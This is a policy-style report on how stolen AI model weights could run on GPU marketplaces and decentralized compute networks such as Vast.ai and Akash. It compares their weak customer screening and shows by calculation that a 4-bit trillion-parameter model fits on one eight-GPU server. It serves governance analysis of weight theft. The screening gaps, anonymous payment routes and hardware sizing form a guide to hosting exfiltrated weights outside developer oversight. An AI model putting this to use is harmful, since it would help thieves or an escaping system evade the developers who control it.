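# GPU marketplaces and decentralized compute networks as unscreened hosts for stolen AI models

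## What are GPU marketplaces and decentralized compute networks, and why could they host a stolen model?

A GPU marketplace is an online service where owners of computers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in modern AI, rent those computers to strangers. A decentralized compute network offers much the same service, but uses a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) and a digital token to handle matching, payment or rewards. These services attract customers with low prices. Vast.ai, which runs one of these marketplaces, claims in its *General FAQ* to cut the cost of GPU computing by a factor of roughly three to five. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Vast.ai*, describes the platform as built mainly for individual developers and hobbyists.

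Someone who has stolen an AI model could use the same machines to run it. To do so, the thief needs a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is far too large for the memory of an ordinary computer, so the thief has to own, borrow or rent GPUs. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, lowers the memory requirement but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits instead of 16, the weights take up a quarter of the memory.

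A thief who rents machines also has to get past any customer screening the provider does. This screening, also known as know-your-customer (KYC), means verifying who a customer is and checking them against risk criteria. Platforms differ in how much they screen, and those that screen little are the likely candidates for hosting a stolen model.

Much thinking about AI governance started from the assumption that companies train and run powerful models on large, expensive clusters of machines, which regulators can find and track. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) called this the "Big Compute" paradigm and worried that smaller, open and decentralized models would fall outside it. A stolen frontier model also falls outside it, because the developer has already paid for the training and the thief needs only enough hardware for inference, which for a single copy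 is a small fraction of a training cluster.

### Four kinds of supplier

A host owns or operates a machine offered for rent, a renter runs software on it, and a platform is the company or protocol that connects them and settles payment.

Vast.ai, for example, is a marketplace run by one company. According to its definitions page, *Concepts*, its hosts range from individuals with a single gaming PC to data centers with the highest reliability grade, and each host sets its own prices. On *Live marketplace prices*, a page for prospective hosts, the company offers to find customers, bill them, guard against fraud and schedule jobs. TensorDock works similarly. Under its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024), the company contracts with any "individual or entity" that supplies computing power, and its registered users rent that power.

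Akash is a token-based network. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* describes a reverse auction in which renters post what they need and the price they will pay, and hosts (which Akash calls providers) compete for the work. Holders of the network's token, AKT, stake it to secure the blockchain and vote with it on changes. Since 2026, computing has been priced in dollars. The protocol uses the renter's payment to buy and destroy AKT, and issues a stable credit called ACT that hosts receive as pay.

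Salad, a company in Utah, pools consumer PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that it lists more than 60,000 daily active consumer GPUs from $0.02 an hour, and that card owners receive what remains after the platform's cut. The 60,000 GPUs do not amount to capacity for a frontier model, because a large model needs many GPUs working closely together and these sit in separate homes on separate internet connections. Two newer competitors, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, are aiming at smaller open-source models. They run each job in an environment sealed off from the rest of the host's machine, with hard limits on memory, storage and network access, so their customers have much less freedom than someone who rents a whole server and logs in to it.

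The remaining kind is the small independent provider, a cloud company that rents out GPUs it owns or leases. One example is GMI Cloud, which is far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. Its *Reseller Agreement* lets other firms market its services to their own customers, though GMI Cloud may cancel orders that fail its credit and compliance checks. The person using GMI Cloud's machines may therefore be a reseller's customer.

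These four kinds overlap considerably. Nanos and colleagues rented a test machine through Vast.ai that was in Czechia, and a lookup of its IP address pointed to E-Infra or Zoner Cloud. If that guess is right, an established provider was supplying a marketplace that did not show the provider's name. QuickPod, another marketplace, lets hosts open a branded storefront, according to its *Overview*, which makes a host look rather like a small cloud company. Akash's providers were mostly data centers, but in February 2026 it began admitting home computers with RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards through a program called Homenode (Akash, 2026). Adding up the capacity of the four kinds therefore risks counting some machines twice, and a rule written for one kind may not cover the same machine when it is offered through another.

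### One rental from listing to payout

To offer a machine for rent on Vast.ai, a host installs the company's management software, lists the machine and sets a price. At this stage the host knows nothing about any renter. Vast.ai learns the machine's GPU model, memory, bandwidth and location, and gives it a reliability score that starts at 60% and rises as the machine proves available. Prospective renters see most of this, but not the host's identity. Nanos and colleagues complain that the platform gives a numerical ID and a country but doesn't name the underlying provider.

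Vast.ai's renters search the listings by hardware, price and location, and can limit the search to data centers whose certificates the company has verified. Accepting an offer creates a rental contract, which Vast.ai defines as an agreement between the renter and the host for that one rental. On Akash, hosts instead bid on renters' orders. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains that the renter posts an order to the blockchain with the resources needed and a maximum price. Hosts' software has about five minutes to evaluate the order and submit bids, and the renter accepts one. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* also describes a system of attestations that helps renters be more selective about hosts. The order, the bids and the resulting lease all go on the ledger, so an outsider can see that a certain account has leased certain resources from a certain host, but the ledger shows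 account addresses rather than names.

Renters on both Vast.ai and Akash must put up money before they can use a machine. Vast.ai's renters buy credits, and *Billing* says they can pay by card through the payment company Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. Vast.ai never sees the card number, so information about a renter is split between the platform and the payment company. The index of *Vast.ai Documentation* lists functions for retrieving an account's past IP addresses, its invoices and the logs of its rented machines, so the company either holds these records or can get them. On Akash, the renter locks a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, roughly $5, in an escrow account on the blockchain. Akash's *Core Concepts* describes two main ways to use the network, a web console and a command line that works with the renter's own digital wallet. Someone who buys credit by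 card in the console leaves a record with a payment company, while the blockchain by itself shows a wallet's address and what it spent.

Vast.ai almost always gives the renter a container, a package of software that runs in isolation on the host's operating system. Occasionally it provides a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. On Akash, the renter sends a detailed specification, called the manifest, directly to the host, whose software fetches the container and usually has it running within a minute. The host learns from the manifest which container the renter wants and how it is configured, but the manifest is not recorded on the public blockchain, which holds only the outline of the deal.

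The renter then loads software and data, which could include a stolen model. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning that customers run software of their choice. On Vast.ai, they connect over an encrypted link and copy in what they like, without having to declare what the files are. The company charges for every byte transferred in or out, so a transfer of several hundred gigabytes will appear on the bill, but it would look much the same as a transfer of a large open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to download.

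The host is better placed to find out, since it controls the physical machine. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* says that renters are isolated from one another, but warns that protection from the host "varies significantly" between certified data centers and individuals. That is a concern for honest renters and also for a thief, who would be leaving a very valuable file on a stranger's computer. It is less clear how much this should reassure a developer, because the host would have to look inside a customer's container, which a reputable host has promised not to do, and then recognize what was there.

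Last, the host gets paid. Vast.ai's first payout takes two weeks, according to its *Common Questions* for hosts, and the money goes through firms such as PayPal, Wise and Stripe, which need to know whom they are paying. According to QuickPod's *Payouts & Taxes*, a host in the United States who earns $600 or more in a year receives a tax form. QuickPod or its payment partner cannot issue that form without knowing who the host is. A marketplace that pays in ordinary money may therefore know more about its hosts than about its renters. Akash instead pays hosts from escrow with every new block on the chain, about every six seconds. At a price of one hundredth of an ACT per block, the host earns about $6 an hour. The host's own software withdraws the earnings, as Akash's *Provider Service Overview* describes, and the ledger records only a transfer between accounts.

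### Three meanings of "decentralized"

The word "decentralized" covers several properties that don't always occur together. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of AI projects built on blockchains, score decentralization separately for data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance, and they count a system as decentralized if it meets "some or all" of these. That test is so broad that the label is of little use to a regulator. When assessing where a stolen model could be hosted, it is more useful to distinguish who owns the hardware, who matches customers with hardware and handles the money, and who has legal control.

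Vast.ai is decentralized only in its hardware. Many people own the machines, but one company, Vast.ai Inc., runs the search page, takes the payments and pays the hosts. It is also the legal entity that signs the *Data Processing Agreement* with customers. A government that wanted to impose a duty on the marketplace could address it to this company.

Akash also has dispersed hardware, and its matching and payment run on a blockchain. It is less clear who legally controls the network. Token holders vote on major decisions. Akash (2026) announced on November 2 that the network would move to another blockchain, Solana, over 24 months, after a proposal passed with 97% in favor. But a company called Overclock Labs maintains the code and coordinates development, and it has bought Cloudmos, a community developer for the network (Horn, *Overclock Labs Joins Forces With Cloudmos to Advance the Akash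 Supercloud*). Under Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who uses Homenode enters into a contract with Overclock Labs Inc. A foundation also pays for community programs and has been taking a larger part in carrying out proposals. Blockworks says the purpose is to "distribute compliance responsibility away from Overclock Labs", which suggests that the people involved think legal responsibility currently sits with the company and would like to spread it.

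So a network can distribute its hardware, and even its payments, while legal control stays concentrated. But a company that is legally responsible for a website and code may still be unable to stop a lease between two strangers on a ledger it does not own. Other networks claim to be more decentralized. OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* describes the project as a decentralized network with "no single centralized owner". OctaSpace has an interest in describing itself this way, and a court could well disregard the description and hold responsible whoever writes the software, runs the website or collects the fees.

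How much this matters depends on how much usable capacity these suppliers have in total and whether a legal duty to screen customers could cover it. A node is a single server whose GPUs, typically eight of the data-center type, are joined by fast internal links. It is usable only if its memory can hold a full quantized copy of the model together with the working data, so headline counts of graphics cards don't measure usable capacity. The legal question arises because the machine's owner, the party that takes the money and the party that could refuse the customer may be three different people, and software may fill some of these roles.

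## What must a renter or a hardware owner prove before joining?

Most renters have to show that they control an email address and can pay. A host usually has to show more if it wants to be paid in ordinary money. A host paid in tokens may give only a name, an email address and a wallet.

### Checks on renters

A new Vast.ai customer creates an account, confirms an email address and adds credit, according to the company's *Sign up and rent your first GPU*. Clore.ai, a marketplace with its own token, describes much the same steps in its *FAQ*, with payment in cryptocurrency. Akash's web console accepts a Google or GitHub login or a six-digit code sent by email, according to its *Console Onboarding Guide*. An emailed code proves only that someone can read the inbox. A Google or GitHub login is a little more useful to an investigator because those companies keep records about the account, but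 it doesn't prove anyone's legal name.

Payment reveals more, but mostly to the bank that issued the card. The bank has normally verified the cardholder's identity and can name that person to an investigator with a court order. Like Vast.ai, the independent provider Verda leaves card details to Stripe and receives only billing information, according to Verda's *Privacy Policy*. The cardholder may also be the renter's employer rather than the renter, and a valid card doesn't show what the customer plans to run.

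When a customer pays from a crypto wallet, the public ledger shows no name, so a platform learns almost nothing about a new customer from the address. After a theft, investigators may be able to identify the customer if they bought the coins at an exchange that verifies its users. Clore.ai's *Privacy Policy* lists identity-verification firms among the companies with which it shares data, so Clore.ai presumably checks some users more closely than its sign-up steps suggest.

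Platforms also check payments, mainly to catch fraud. io.net, a token-based network that also takes cards, describes several of these checks in *What payment methods does io.net accept*, last updated in April 2026. It scores payments for risk by IP address, limits how often a new account can pay and reviews large first deposits by hand. For some foreign cards it also requires 3D Secure, in which the bank confirms the purchase with the cardholder. These checks can save the platform from having to refund the owners of stolen cards, but they aren't designed to detect stolen models, which cost the platform nothing.

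io.net examines a customer more closely when that customer wants to pay later. A business that spends at least $5,000 a month can ask for monthly invoices, but it must be a legal entity, pass a credit check and sign a master agreement. This establishes that a real company stands behind the account. io.net makes the check because it is about to lend that company money, in effect. Most marketplace customers pay in advance, so the platform has much less commercial reason to find out who they are.

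Some companies ask for more at the start, or keep the right to. CUDO, a GPU marketplace, may require verification and information about the customer as a condition of access. San Francisco Compute, which runs a marketplace for time on GPU servers, requires customers to apply for an account and complete an onboarding process under its terms of November 2025. Each person who uses a company's account must apply separately. But San Francisco Compute gives no warranty about its customers' "identity, character or conduct". Such disclaimers are routine, but this one means that nobody else can safely treat an approved account as a verified identity.

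San Francisco Compute handles sanctions by having customers declare that they and their affiliates are not in embargoed countries, on US lists of restricted parties, or acting for anyone who is. The company can close an account if the declaration is false. Actual sanctions screening means comparing a customer's name with the lists, which is of little use unless the platform has already established that the name is real.

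Government ID would supply that name. Under its March 2026 terms, MicroDC, a small and little-known marketplace, requires both renters and hosts to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government-issued ID and complete a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present at the camera. MicroDC is too small to show whether a marketplace with many thousands of customers could apply such a rule without losing them.

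### Checks on hosts

Paying and taxing hosts does require closer checks, mostly in the United States. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company, tells prospective hosts in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Stripe asks for a social security number to verify that paying them is legal. A taxpayer number identifies a host more directly than a bank card identifies a renter, because it links the host to a person or business in government records rather than to a bank.

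How Vast.ai collects hosts' tax details depends on the payment company they use, according to its *Guide to Taxes*. Hosts who use Stripe give it their name, address and a personal or business taxpayer number, while PayPal handles its users' tax forms. US hosts who use Wise must send Vast.ai a W-9, the form businesses use to collect a US payee's taxpayer number (Stripe, *What is Form W-9?*). Vast.ai therefore holds some hosts' tax details but would have to ask a payment company about others. Neither Vast.ai nor QuickPod provides tax documents to hosts outside the United States. Payment companies still have to identify these hosts, but there is no US tax record for them.

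When a network pays hosts in tokens, there isn't even a payment company to check who they are. People who host through Akash's Homenode program prove about as little as renters do. They give a name, an email address and a wallet address, and declare that they are not under sanctions. Akash sends their earnings straight to the wallet.

Akash's larger hosts can apply for an audit, which checks their machines much more closely than their identities. The applicant publishes an organization name, a working email address, a website, a location and the name of the facility that houses the equipment. A test program then runs for about an hour to check whether the hardware performs as advertised. Akash's *Provider Audit* describes these steps in detail, but its checklist doesn't include a government ID check. The applicant's details go on the public ledger, so anyone can look up who claims to run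 an audited machine, but not who is renting it.

*AEP-86*, a proposal for changing the Akash network, would sort hosts into five levels of trust. At the lowest, "Permissionless", nobody has verified more than the host's registration and that its software responds. At the second, an auditor links the host to a business registration, an internet domain or a digital credential. At the third, a domain alone is not enough, and the host must also put up collateral that it can lose for misrepresenting its hardware. Renters could then refuse hosts below a chosen level. The proposal is meant to protect honest customers from bad hosts, so it would do little to help a host identify its customers.

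Other platforms also assess quality. Voltage Park considers applicants' hardware, response times and professionalism. On Vast.ai, "verified" means that a machine has passed automated tests, though a certified data center is easier to locate than a person with a gaming PC. San Francisco Compute's *Supplier TOS* also forbids suppliers from hiding their identity or contact information. OctaSpace lets one account act as both host and renter.

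Companies that extend credit or hold large deposits have their own reasons to look harder at expensive orders, but orders for many machines may also get a closer look. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai offers clusters of linked machines only on request, which gives its staff a chance to ask questions. The published requirements compare as follows, by type of check.

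| Type of check | Renters | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Email at Vast.ai and Clore.ai; email or an outside login at Akash; email and phone at MicroDC | Name and email for Akash's Homenode; email, website and location for an Akash audit |
| Payment identity | Card or cryptocurrency at Vast.ai and io.net; card through Stripe at Verda | Stripe, PayPal or Wise at Vast.ai; wallet for Akash's Homenode |
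| Government identification | ID document and liveness check at MicroDC | The same at MicroDC; taxpayer number for US hosts at Voltage Park |
| Company verification | Legal entity and credit check for invoicing at io.net | Business registration as one option in Akash's proposal |
| Sanctions | Customer's declaration at San Francisco Compute | Host's declaration for Akash's Homenode |
| Extra checks for large orders | Review of large first deposits at io.net; clusters on request at Vast.ai | Collateral that rises with capacity in Akash's proposal |

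### How a large cloud company compares

A new customer who asks a large cloud company for eight data-center GPUs may not face a stricter identity check at sign-up. Akamai, a large cloud and content-delivery company, requires a valid payment method "to confirm your identity", though businesses can instead apply for up to $5,000 in credits without a card. Akamai does not let new customers spend their free credit on GPUs, and Akash's $1 trial credit likewise covers only ordinary processors.

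The more important difference comes after sign-up. The largest clouds commonly cap the number of GPUs a new account can start, so a customer who wants eight has to request an increase. The provider can then look at the account's history and ask about the intended use. It has business reasons for this, since GPUs are scarce and clouds often bill after use. The request doesn't prove who the customer is, but it delays them and gives the provider a chance to refuse. A marketplace that lists an eight-GPU machine for immediate rental has no equivalent step unless it adds one.

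### Rules, complaints and records after sign-up

Acceptable-use terms generally give a platform enough authority to remove a stolen model it knows about. San Francisco Compute forbids any use that infringes or misappropriates intellectual property. It may monitor customers' activity and data to check compliance, and may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the terms. TensorDock forbids malware and unauthorized access to other people's systems, which would cover many of the attacks a thief might use the model for. It can suspend or throttle customers whose network traffic far exceeds that of similar users.

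Hosts have difficulty finding out about misuse. E2E Networks, a cloud company that rents out servers directly, receives complaints from security services, spam blacklists, industry contacts and its own customers. According to its *Abuse*, it first sends the account holder a warning email. That is reasonable if the account holder has been hacked, but it would alert a thief. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* provides for immediate suspension when the company discovers illegal content, and allows it to report suspected crimes to the police with the relevant data. Both companies depend on someone noticing the misuse. Outsiders complain about spam and network attacks because they are affected by them, but a thief could use a stolen model without disturbing anyone. The developer would have the strongest reason to complain, but would first have to learn where the model was running.

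Vast.ai's records could help investigators identify a customer. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may disclose personal information in response to a subpoena, a court order or a request from law enforcement. It keeps some information after a customer closes an account, along with a history of changed details, and may compare accounts to find people using several identities. An unverified name may be false, but login and payment records can still lead investigators to another company with more information about the customer.

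All these documents set out what a company may do, which is weak evidence of what it does. Akash's changes to its free trial are better evidence. In July 2025, Akash's *Console* (2025) acknowledged that the trial required neither sign-up nor a card, and set out a plan to require both while raising the free credit from $10 to $100. The current onboarding guide requires sign-up but not a card, and offers $1. Akash's stated reasons were largely commercial: trial users were tying up machines, and it wanted more of them to become paying customers. A platform can drop a check added for such reasons when its marketing changes. Figures on suspended accounts, or records of how platforms handled known misuse, would be much better evidence of enforcement than the platforms' terms.

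Hosts might notice what the platform misses, but they also have limited information. An Akash host learns which container the renter wants only after the renter has accepted its bid, though it can then close the lease. In *Provider Content Moderation*, Murty (2024) proposed giving Akash's hosts a shared database of known offensive applications, which they could adapt and use to block unwanted work. The proposal was still a draft at its last update, in July 2025. Such a database could help hosts recognize a program that someone had already reported, but the same inference software can run a stolen model or an open-weight one, so the program's name would not show which kind the renter was running.

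Heavy GPU use wouldn't reveal a stolen model either, since Vast.ai tells hosts to expect renters to run their GPUs near full capacity. Vast.ai also has no established way for a host to message a renter, so a suspicious host would have to take the matter to the company. Some machines offer confidential computing, an encrypted environment that the host's operator cannot inspect, and Akash's proposal would have auditors record which hosts provide it. This is valuable protection for honest customers, but it would also prevent a host who wanted to help a developer from looking inside and identifying the model.

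## What hardware does a quantized frontier model need?

A single server with eight recent data-center GPUs can run a model of about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) at 4 bits per weight. Developers of closed frontier models mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so a large open-weight model has to stand in for these models. Mistral Large 4 is a suitable one. The French company Mistral AI published its weights on October 29, 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

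### Memory

The memory a model needs is the sum of three terms:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + key-value cache + overhead

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes, so a 4-bit parameter takes half a byte.

The key-value cache holds the model's working data about the text so far. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For every earlier token, each layer of the model needs two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The software keeps these lists in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. In the standard design, their size is:

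cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer, and the 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The last factor includes every token in every conversation open on the server, so the cache grows with conversation length and the number of users.

*Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a deployment guide from the cloud company Vultr, lists 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168 for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4. The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. If every layer cached a key and a value of that length, at two bytes per number, each token would take up about 1.75 MB. The cache for a conversation of 64,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel, would then fill 112 GB.

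Recent large models avoid most of this memory use by sharing keys and values among several heads or by storing a compressed version of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with the same number of layers and hidden size, uses a compression method called multi-head latent attention, which stores 576 numbers per layer for each token. The same 64,000 tokens then need about 4.5 GB. But the software has to support the method. In *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a user describes turning it off to get a 119-billion-parameter model working on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The cache grew so much that the user had to cap conversations at 40,000 tokens.

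The last term, overhead, covers intermediate results, buffers for exchanging data between GPUs, and the software itself. A few gigabytes per GPU is a reasonable allowance.

### A worked example

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of each layer consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Large 4 has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus one shared expert that always runs. The server still has to store all 128, because the next token may use a different four. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while the number active for each token strongly affects speed, because the GPUs must read those parameters from memory.

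Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the earlier preview's active count as 49 to 52 billion. The difference doesn't affect memory requirements and changes the speed calculation by about 6%.

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the model's 1.05 trillion weights take 525 GB. Eight GPUs with 80 GB each, such as NVIDIA's H100, hold 640 GB, which leaves 115 GB for the cache and overhead. Eight GPUs with 141 GB each, such as the H200, hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 603 GB.

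The actual 4-bit file is larger than this, at about 610 GB (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). That leaves 30 GB on eight H100s. If overhead takes 3 GB per GPU, only 6 GB remains for the cache, so the server might start but could serve very little.

Files described as "4-bit" exceed the formula because they also contain numbers stored at higher precision. NVIDIA cut the routed experts in its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra to 4 bits but kept the shared experts at 8 bits and the attention layers at 16, because some parts of a model tolerate rounding worse than others. The file shrank from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB, a factor of 3.2 where the formula would give 4. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which alone raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. If Mistral used this format for Large 4, the scaling factors would bring the file to about 590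 GB, and a few layers at higher precision could account for the rest.

Mistral's hardware advice also suggests that eight H100s are too few. Lautier reports that the company asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs to run the 4-bit version. According to Vultr's *dynamo executive summary*, an eight-B200 server has 1.43 TB of memory, so four B200s have about 715 GB, or 75 GB more than eight H100s.

The formula works well for Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. At 8 bits, its weights take 675 GB, which fits on eight H200s but not eight H100s. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of the widely used inference software vLLM, recommends eight H200s for that version. At 4 bits, the weights take about 338 GB, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says the compressed model can run on a single server with eight A100s or eight H100s. At 16 bits, the weights would take 1,350 GB and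 need more than one eight-GPU server, even with H200s.

### Speed

To produce a token, the GPUs have to read every active weight from memory once. For a single conversation this reading usually limits the speed more than the arithmetic does, which gives a simple upper bound:

tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so eight can read 26.8 TB per second. With 49 billion active parameters at 4 bits, each token requires reading 24.5 GB. This limits generation to about 1,100 tokens per second, or about 1,030 with Mistral's figure of 52 billion active parameters. The limit falls as a conversation gets longer because the GPUs must also read a growing cache.

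Actual speeds are far lower. The closest published figures come from smaller models or larger machines than this example. rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3*, a reference page that relays measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives about 60 tokens a second for Large 3. The page is a weak source, and the figure is for commercial services whose hardware it doesn't state. The formula's ceiling for Large 3 on eight H200s at 8 bits is about 940 tokens a second, so the measured speed is around 6% of that. In 2025, Unsloth's *Llama 4*, a guide from a company that makes quantization tools, reported about 40 tokens a second for the 402-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick on two 48 GB GPUs. The model file was 122 GB, more than the GPUs' combined 96 GB, so part of the model must have been in slower memory.

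Part of the gap comes from delays that the formula leaves out. To generate 1,100 tokens a second, a model with 61 layers must finish each layer in about 15 microseconds. Within that time the GPUs must start several operations, combine their results and choose the next experts. Each step takes a few microseconds even when there is little data to move. The work may also be split unevenly. If the four chosen experts are on two of the eight GPUs, the other six wait.

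Older chips also have to convert 4-bit weights to a larger format before they can multiply them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* lists a saving in memory but no expected speed-up over the 8-bit version on A100s and H100s, although the formula predicts that halving the bits doubles the speed. Multi-token prediction can raise speed above the formula's ceiling, which applies only to ordinary generation of one token per pass. The model drafts several tokens with little compute and checks them in one pass, so each reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

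The rest of the gap is a commercial choice. Services batch many conversations together so that the GPUs can use each weight for several users every time they read it. Each user gets a slower response, but the server produces far more text in total. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches, since different users need different experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly, 32 conversations will together use about 64% of Large 4's experts at each step, and 256 will use practically all of them. Eight H100s take about 20 milliseconds to read all 525 GB, so they can make at most 51 passes a second. With 256 conversations, they could generate at most about 13,000 tokens a second in total, or 51 for each user, if they had enough memory for every conversation's cache. Eight H100s would not have enough left after loading the 610 GB file, but eight H200s might.

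NVIDIA's published results allow a rough comparison with practice. Its rack of 72 linked GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, runs Large 3 at over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt while giving each user 40 tokens a second. NVIDIA claims this is up to ten times the performance of H200s. If the tenfold difference holds at the same speed per user, an eight-H200 server drawing about 10 kilowatts would produce around 5,000 tokens a second for 125 users. The bandwidth ceiling with that many users is about 7,100 tokens a second, so batched inference comes much closer to its limit than a single conversation does. Vultr reports about 124,000 tokens a second from one server with eight B200s, but it was running eight separate copies of a model small enough to fit on one GPU.

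Speed is therefore unlikely to stop a thief who has enough memory. Even 60 tokens a second is several times faster than most people read, and the same server could run dozens of conversations or automated tasks at once.

### How much quality is lost

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value that the smaller format can represent. NVIDIA's 4-bit format has only eight non-negative values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software divides the weights into small blocks and multiplies these values by a scale chosen for each block. One unusually large weight can make the others in its block less accurate. If the largest is 60, the scale has to be 10 to reach it, and a weight of 2 then rounds to zero. Much of the skill in quantization is in choosing scales that limit this error.

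Quantizing a model to 8 bits, and usually to 4, lowers its test scores only slightly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy and the length of their reasoning changed little when the weights, intermediate results and cache were cut to 8 bits, or when only the weights were cut to 4.

Quantizing to 3 bits reduced performance much more. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, AWQ, a common method, lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% at 3 bits. The average length of the reasoning also grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400, so the model needed 4.5 times as much computing. GPTQ, another method, kept accuracy at 71.6% with reasoning 32% longer than at full precision. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the number of bits.

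Larger models withstand quantization better. At 3 bits with AWQ, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17.5% to 4.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while a 14-billion-parameter one lost an average of only 4.0% across tests. If this pattern continues, a frontier model should lose even less. But a trillion parameters is far more than 14 billion, and losses that don't show up on easy tasks may appear on hard ones. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), which tested Qwen3 and Phi-4 models at 4 and 3 bits, found little change on general tasks but larger losses on reasoning, especially on AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems. Qwen3-4B's AIME25 score dropped sharply even at 4 bits.

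The evidence on models nearer the frontier comes mostly from their developers. NVIDIA claims that the 4-bit Nemotron 3 Ultra matches the 16-bit version on nearly every benchmark, but it also sells the chips that run this format fastest. Mistral's account of Large 3 is more useful because the company reports that the 4-bit version performed worse in conversations longer than about 64,000 tokens, and it recommends the 8-bit version for those. Large 4 at 8 bits would need at least 1,050 GB, which still fits on eight H200s but leaves at most 78 GB for everything else. Someone running a stolen model on very long documents might therefore need a larger server than the 4-bit calculation suggests.

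So far, agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, have kept their final scores well when quantized, though they might lose more accuracy than other models because a mistake at one step can ruin those that follow. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents at 16 and 4 bits in ten combinations of model and task, using models that included Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and found no clear change in any of them. The largest difference was 4.6 points, and half of the 4-bit agents scored slightly higher. In the most informative comparison, the 4-bit agent did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55.

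*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reached a similar result with three sizes of Qwen 3.5. The 4-bit agents scored between 1.3 points lower and 8.0 points higher than the 16-bit ones, and all of these differences could be due to chance. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits also beat a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits while using less memory. This suggests that a thief with limited hardware could still do better with a heavily compressed frontier model than with a small model at full precision.

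Final scores may miss some of the damage from quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* argues that an agent can make more errors along the way and still finish within a test's limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave coding agents 115 easy and medium problems from OJBench, a competitive programming test, and found that 4-bit models could keep their accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways. The study excluded the hard problems because every model scored zero on them, so it cannot show what quantization does at the limit of a model's ability, where a stolen frontier model would be worth more than a free one.

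*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes a study of twelve agent tasks by Dong and colleagues. At 4 bits, the models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on tasks modeled on real applications. This is the most worrying result for a thief, because a loss that large could erase much of a closed model's lead over the best open-weight ones. It is hard to reconcile with the flat scores in the newer studies, though different models, tasks and quantization methods may explain some of the difference. A reasonable guess for a frontier model at 4 bits is a small loss on ordinary tasks and an uncertain, possibly larger one on long and difficult work.

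Below 3 bits, the model needs much less hardware. Unsloth's versions of Large 4 take 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit, according to Lautier, who notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality they lose. Eight H100s could hold any of these versions comfortably. But given the quality that smaller models lose at 3 bits, a thief who relied on one would be taking a considerable risk.

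### Closed models and larger sizes

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size only roughly. One approach infers it from the price and speed of the developer's service, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty in such estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware or how many users share it. Li instead estimates size by asking models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li tested 201 models from 27 developers. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total size, which determines memory needs, explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, while active size explained 41%. Some closed models refuse many questions for safety reasons and so appear to know less than they do. For these, Li's method gives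 only a lower bound on size.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also estimates lower bounds on model size, but from how much of well-known texts a model has memorized. For some developers, these bounds rise steeply from one generation to the next, while other developers seem to keep their models under a fixed size. A lower bound can show that a model is too big for a certain server, but not that it would fit.

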